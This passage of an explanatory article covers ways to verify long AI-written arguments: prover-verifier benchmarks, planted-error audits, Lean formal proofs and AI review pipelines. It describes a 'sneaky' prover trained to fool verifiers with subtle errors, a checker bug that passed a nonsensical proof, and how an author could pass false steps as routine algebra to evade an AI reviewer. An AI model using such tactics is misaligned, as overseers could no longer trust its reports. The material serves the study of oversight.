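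No people took part in these tests, and Zhang and colleagues say that whether people can do such checks reliably "remains untested". They propose a study in which three groups get the same total time. One group would review each argument as a whole, another would check small pieces of evidence laid out in advance, and the third would request those pieces from the model.

### Agents that have to prove true claims

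*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used computer programs as verifiers and tested only the provers. Its benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can use tools, for example to run code) has ten minutes and one attempt to prove a true claim.

In 36 tasks, the agent sends a single piece of evidence. In 40 others, it has to answer the verifier's questions over several rounds, and some of these tasks use the sum-check protocol. In another, the agent has to prove that two graphs are different, rather than the same graph with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the agent which one it was, as in the wine tasting. It does this 24 times, so an agent with a false claim would have to guess right every time. In all 40 interactive tasks, the chance that the verifier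 accepts a false claim is below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. The last 24 tasks use existing proof-checking software, such as Lean.

The table shows four of the 11 combinations of model and software that Shu and colleagues tested, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Single piece of evidence (36) | Several rounds (40) | Proof-checking software (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
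| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Every claim was true, so each failure left a true claim unproved. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16 of the interactive tasks, but it had found a suitable method in eight of those. Seven of its failures involved practical faults, such as formatting a message badly or losing track of the exchange. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra failed 31, 18 of them involving practical faults.

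Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit, raised Terra's passes on the interactive tasks from 9 to 14. General hints about the method left the number at 9, but telling Terra how each task was constructed and suggesting a strategy raised it to 22. Removing Sol's usual tools, so that it could only contact the verifier, reduced its passes on 18 of the single-message tasks from 12 to 2.

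The pass rates partly reflect how Shu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if Sol could complete it after seeing a worked solution and at least one weaker model failed without one. The benchmark also has no false claims, so it doesn't test whether an agent could deceive a verifier. The limit on that risk comes from the mathematics, which applies to these exact programs but not to a lawyer reading prose.

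If such a verifier accepted a claim, a company could rely on it, but a rejection would be poor evidence that the claim was false. Shu and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, having the agent try to prove both a claim and its opposite in separate sessions. If exactly one proof passed, the company would learn whether the claim was true, even if nobody had known beforehand.

### Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check

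In an earlier study, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the prover and the verifier together, using grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them.

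They then had the model play two roles against a much smaller verifier. The model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" prover and with incorrect ones when it played the "sneaky" prover. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier rounds.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to learn to fool the verifier, and people became better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. In the main human experiment, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

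The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler. In one late solution, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, but this comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Its ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy.

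*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to translate the first model's solutions into a form that is easier to check. The solutions appeared to become more legible without the system losing accuracy, but the researchers left tests with people for future work.

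### How little evidence there is on long reports

Hardly any published trials test the lawyer's task of reading a small part of a very long argument and deciding whether to accept it. The closest is the experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against companies' official filings. Each brief had nine figures, and the reviewer chose how many to check.

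When the experimenter gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, though it tended to check either everything or nothing. When the experimenter told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used one model as the reviewer and no people, and a brief with nine figures is far shorter than a report of 10,000 steps.

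There is more evidence on checkers that read a whole document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find those 71 errors, or about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 errors planted in papers on AI. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, or 83%.

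### Measuring a procedure with planted errors

A company can run a similar trial on its own procedure. Suppose it prepares 60 reports of 200 steps each and plants one flaw in each. A second AI picks the ten most suspicious steps from each report, and a lawyer reads those. They catch 45 of the 60 flaws, or 75%.

The true catch rate could be higher or lower because 60 is a small number. The Wilson interval, which Sedoc and colleagues use for their results, gives a range of plausible values. With n reports and an observed rate p, the ends of the 95% interval are

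(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 45 flaws caught out of 60, the interval runs from 63% to 84%, so the procedure may miss from 16% to 37% of flaws like these. Narrowing the margin to about five percentage points either way would take around 290 reports. Even if the procedure caught all 60 flaws, its miss rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, by a formula that *Counting the Bandages* applies to clean audits.

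Examining each of the 15 misses can show which part of the procedure failed. Suppose the AI didn't pick the flawed step in ten of them, and the lawyer read and approved it in the other five. Then the AI picked the flawed step in 50 of 60 reports, and the lawyer recognised 45 of those 50. The company would gain more from improving the AI's choice of steps than from training the lawyer.

It also needs to test reports without flaws. Suppose 54 of 60 such reports pass, so the false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval from 5% to 20%. If half of all reports are sound before checking, the probability that a report is sound once it has passed is

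0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 78%.

At the two ends of the interval for missed flaws, this would be 71% and 85%.

Several details of the trial can distort these figures:

- **Expectations.** A lawyer who knows that every report has a flaw will keep looking until one turns up. Mixing in reports without flaws helps, but the lawyer may still search harder than in ordinary work, where flaws might be rare. The reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* changed its behaviour in this way when it believed that errors were rare.
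- **What counts as a catch.** The lawyer should have to name the flawed step and explain the flaw, because a checker that objects to enough steps will include the right one by luck. Litvak used a model to match comments with planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand.
- **Flaws in the same report.** Sixty flaws spread over six reports give less information than one flaw in each of 60, because some reports are easier to check than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) allows for this by calculating its intervals from whole papers instead of individual errors.

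This kind of trial is inefficient when the sample is purely random. If a lawyer reads 300 random steps of a 10,000-step report with one planted flaw, the sample includes the flaw only 3% of the time, so across 60 such reports the lawyer would see a planted flaw about twice. The company can calculate the 3% without a trial, and it can measure how often the lawyer spots a flaw by mixing known flawed steps directly into the steps it hands over.

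### Why planted errors may be easier to find

The 75% applies to the flaws the company planted, and a capable model's own errors may be harder to find. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made the errors harder by deleting text as well as changing it. All seven errors that no system found were deletions, including the removal of one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A company that plants only wrong numbers would not learn how well its procedure finds missing contracts.

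*Auditing AI peer reviewers* graded planted errors by severity and found that nearly every system caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. A company could therefore raise its measured catch rate by planting more blatant errors. Blatant errors can still expose a bad checker. Two open-weight models trained to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the planted errors, even in papers from that field.

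Planting an error can also leave traces that give it away. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 713 pairs of one paper and one planted error, and lists avoiding such traces among the main difficulties. Suppose someone changes the legal limit in step 213 from 24 months to 30 and leaves the rest of the report alone. The later steps still use 24, so comparing one of them with step 213 reveals the error. A model that had misread the law would probably have used 30 throughout.

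A capable model's own errors are ones it missed while writing, so a similar model checking the argument may miss them for the same reason. A person who plants an error knows the right answer, so the error may be one that nobody would make by mistake.

The difference between planted and natural errors matters when a company estimates how many errors remain. If the checker in *To Err Is Human* finds natural errors as often as planted ones, the 263 confirmed mistakes are 60% of the total, and it missed about 175. If it finds only 30% of natural errors, it missed more than 600. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Planted errors could be harder to find than natural ones if the experimenter makes them subtle enough.

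A company can make the test harder by training a model to plant errors that its checkers miss, as Kirchner and colleagues did with the sneaky prover. It can also keep the uncorrected versions of old reports in which errors were later found, and run the procedure on those. These errors occurred naturally, but they include only the ones that somebody eventually noticed.

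## Deciding when a machine should read everything

People sample because they don't have time to read 10,000 steps, but a machine can read them all. In September 2026, a commenter on the blog *Computational Complexity* wrote that Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check, had made the PCP theorem obsolete for proofs. If a program can check every line, a method for checking only a few has little use. The same objection applies to prose if a cheap model can review all of it.

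The objection that a machine could read the whole argument is largely right for formal proofs. With prose, a model can read everything and still miss the one step that matters, so people have to decide how far to trust the model.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What it can miss | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Translating the argument into a formal language | A statement that doesn't mean what people think it means | The statement and its definitions |
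| AI review of the full text | Machine time | Errors that the reviewing model doesn't recognise | What the model flags |
| AI review plus random sampling | Machine time and some of people's time | The same errors, but people can estimate how many | Some of what the model flags and some of what it passes |

### Checking every line of a formal proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how several mathematicians checked the proof that Andrew Wiles presented in 1993. After two months, a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

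In August 2026, dozens of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Lean checked every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. Those agents had a head start because they received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

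The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the August run cost $300,000, based on the list price of a comparable model. The later run produced a third as much output. At the $40 per million tokens (word fragments) given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that output would cost about $80,000.

People had very little left to read. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. A program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, also recompiled the code and looked for cheating. The Next Web reports that he inspected about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs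 and found that they only set up a convenient shortcut.

Nobody had to read the definitions the agents wrote along the way, because the theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A bad definition elsewhere could make a proof harder to find but couldn't change what the theorem means. A false intermediate statement would also have done little harm, because Lean would have rejected any proof of it. The agents checked one another's statements mainly to avoid wasting time on false ones.

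Lean's manual recommends stricter checks when the author of a proof may be trying to mislead, a category that includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The overseer writes the statement in a separate file that the prover can't change. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, that several independently written checkers accept it, and that it uses no unapproved assumptions. These precautions matter because the software around the checker can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean's editor mark a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. Listing the proof's assumptions revealed the trick.

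### Checking the question

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes a division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." A theorem's proof may be too long for anyone to read, but its statement is usually short. Miranda argues that comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning takes far less work than checking the proof, but warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

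It is easy to write a formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim. Suppose the company wants a proof that no contract exceeds the 24-month storage limit, and someone writes the claim as "for every contract, 24 minus the storage period is at least 0". Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, and subtraction stops at zero, so 24 − 36 = 0. The statement is therefore true of contract 17, despite its 36-month storage period, and would be true for any other storage period. A model could prove it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

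*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks that researchers use to test AI provers. In 398 cases, a program could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. One problem about repeating sequences had contradictory assumptions. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could "solve" the problem without reasoning about sequences.

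A proof can also be correct and useless. Lean's documentation for comparator describes a task in which a model must determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is true or false. The model could give the hypothesis itself as its answer and prove that the answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the prover has to supply a definition as well as a proof.

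#### Testing a statement before anyone proves it

People can test a formal statement the way programmers test code. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 of these that didn't match the intended mathematics. Reviewers who know the subject read each submission, and contributors prove simple facts about new definitions to check that the definitions behave as expected. AI provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and most of their successes expose a mistake in the wording.

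The company could do the same with its storage rule. Before asking for a proof about the real contracts, the lawyer could make up a contract that allows 36 months and check that the rule rejects it. The faulty rule would fail this test.

It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof, so the prover can't change it to fit the proof. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time used a statement already in the collection. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends something similar. Anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", so an expert has to confirm what it means unless Mathlib's maintainers have already done so.

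#### When the statement is long too

Miranda's division of labour works well for Fermat's Last Theorem because the question fits on one line. In the compliance report, the claim also depends on what each contract and sign-up form contains. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 steps report facts from documents or judge what they mean, and the other 3,000 combine those results. With a formal proof covering those 3,000, the lawyer could pick all 300 steps to read from the remaining 7,000, which would raise the chance of reading step 214 from 3% to 4.3%.

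Miranda expects that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed in a sufficiently rich formal language. Someone would still have to compare the formal definition of "agree" with the law, and the facts about each customer with the forms.

### Having a model review the full text

A model can read the whole report without needing a formal version of it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to make such a review catch more errors without raising more false alarms. They separate the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter.

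1. A model divides a solution into two parts, then divides each part again where that makes sense.
2. An error proposer examines the whole solution and each part. It lists possible errors and explains why each would make the solution invalid.
3. A validator considers each proposed error 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
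4. The solution's score is the largest number of "serious" verdicts that any one error received. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

Judging a specific objection should be easier than searching a long text for an error. In a test on research-level mathematics, the model gpt-oss-120b ranked serious errors above other objections 90% of the time. When it judged whole solutions, it ranked invalid ones as more doubtful than valid ones only 68% of the time.

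The method is "one-sided" because it first limits how many valid solutions the system may reject, then tries to reject as many invalid ones as possible. This suits research, where correct solutions to hard problems are rare and wrongly rejecting one is a serious loss. Nie and colleagues compared it with a vote among 16 separate judgements of the whole solution, allowing each system to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve.

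| Solutions | Invalid ones that pass: voting | Propose and validate | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Research problems from First Proof | 64% | 42% | 38% |

On average over the three sets, the method reduced the number of invalid solutions left for people to review by 46%, or by 57% with a validator trained for the task. More voting would not have achieved the same reduction, since increasing the votes from 16 to 64 made almost no difference on the Putnam or First Proof solutions.

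The saving depends on how rare valid solutions are. If a fraction p of solutions are valid, the system rejects a fraction f of those, and a fraction m of the invalid ones pass, then the number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)m / (p(1 − f)).

When p and f are both 5%, this is 13.8 for the First Proof results with voting, 9.4 with the new method and 8.5 with the trained validator. It would be 20 without a filter.

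The researchers chose the thresholds for these results using the same solutions on which they measured performance. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions to Putnam problems. The method then rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones.

Nie and colleagues also applied the method, with stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. In every preprint, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections. In another paper, it found a mistake that people had missed and that other AI systems had not caught in 12 rounds of review.

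The cost is modest compared with a person's time. On Hard2Verify, the method used about 20,000 tokens per step, which would cost about 50 cents at the list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, or $5,000 for 10,000 steps. Experts took 16 minutes per step to label that benchmark, and at that rate they would need about 2,700 hours. The machine would cost more if every request included the whole 10,000-step report, because the solutions included in full in the tests were much shorter.

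#### What an author could do with a copy of the reviewer

The company's priorities differ from a researcher's. If the machine rejects a sound report, the lawyer has some extra reading to do, but if it passes a false one, the company could be fined. So the company should first limit missed errors and accept more false alarms. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because the validator can't confirm an error that the proposer never flagged. On Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues found that the proposer was already the limiting factor.

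All the measured rates are averages over a fixed collection of solutions, so they don't guarantee soundness against an author who adapts to the reviewer. An author with a copy of the reviewer could test drafts privately and submit one that passes.

An author could also study the reviewer's instructions, which the paper prints in full. They tell the proposer to ignore routine algebra that the solution leaves out, which is sensible for honest work, but a dishonest author could present a false step as routine algebra. The validator's 16 verdicts would not catch that step if the proposer never flagged it, or if the model got it wrong every time.

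Random sampling doesn't have this weakness, because the author can't predict which steps the lawyer will pick.

### Sampling what the machine passed

The two methods work well together. Suppose a model reads all 10,000 steps of a different compliance report, flags 400 and passes 9,600. The lawyer checks 100 flagged steps at random and finds 30 wrong, which suggests about 120 of the 400 are wrong. The lawyer then checks 200 of the passed steps at random and finds one wrong.

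One error in a sample of 200 is 0.5%, which suggests that about 48 of the 9,600 passed steps are wrong. The model would then have missed 48 of about 168 errors, or 29%. But a single error is weak evidence, so the table uses the Wilson interval from the previous section. It treats the 120 errors the model caught as exact, although that number is uncertain too.

| Passed steps read | Found wrong | Wrong steps the model passed, with 95% range | Share of errors the model missed, with range |
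|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 (0–181) | 0% (0–60%) |
| 200 | 1 | 48 (8–267) | 29% (7–69%) |
| 200 | 3 | 144 (49–414) | 55% (29–78%) |
| 2,000 | 10 | 48 (26–88) | 29% (18–42%) |

Even if the lawyer finds nothing wrong in 200 of the steps the reviewing model passed, the model may have missed more errors than it caught. Narrowing the range of possible missed errors takes far more reading than the lawyer can do for one report. The company could combine samples from ten similar reports to get 2,000 steps, provided that neither the reviewing model nor the prover changes while the samples are collected. If the prover learned which errors the reviewing model misses, the old estimate would be useless.

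This sample measures how well the machine detects the prover's own mistakes, which a trial with planted errors does not. The result still depends on the lawyer's ability to recognise those mistakes. A flagged step comes with an explanation of what might be wrong, so the lawyer will probably recognise a larger share of the errors in flagged steps than in passed ones. The machine's true miss rate would then be higher than the estimate. Even careful experts overlook errors. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that experts had marked as valid and found that five were not.

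The best way to divide the lawyer's time depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose the report has one wrong step, the model flags it 70% of the time, and the lawyer always recognises it when they read it.

| How the lawyer spends 300 readings | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 300 random steps, without the model | 3% |
| 100 flagged, 200 passed | 18% |
| 280 flagged, 20 passed | 49% |
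| 300 flagged | 53% |

If the lawyer reads 200 passed steps, the company learns more about the model, but the lawyer is likely to miss the error in this report. If the lawyer reads 20 passed steps per report, the chance of finding the error is almost as high as if the lawyer read none, and the company has 2,000 readings after 100 reports.

### Choosing a method for each kind of argument

If a formal language can express the claim and everything it relies on, the company should ask for a formal proof and have a computer check all of it, which makes sampling lines of the proof unnecessary. People should write or approve the statement before the prover starts, test it on simple cases, and read every definition it uses. If the claim also relies on a table of facts from documents, people have to check that table with one of the methods for informal arguments.

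An informal argument may be robust enough that its conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of the steps contain errors. In that case, a careful reader who checks 299 random steps has a 95% chance of finding an error if the conclusion is false. The lawyer should draw these steps from the whole argument so that the result doesn't depend on the reviewing model. A full review by a model is still useful for finding errors to correct.

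If an argument is fragile and informal, the company should first try to get a shorter argument, an independent one or a weaker claim. If that fails, several different AI systems should review every step, and people should read every step the systems flag and a few of those they pass. This may still not be enough. If half of such reports contain one error, a report that passes is at least 90% likely to be sound only if the procedure misses no more than 11% of the errors. If the company can't show that its procedure is that reliable, it has to have people read every step or make its decision without relying on the report.
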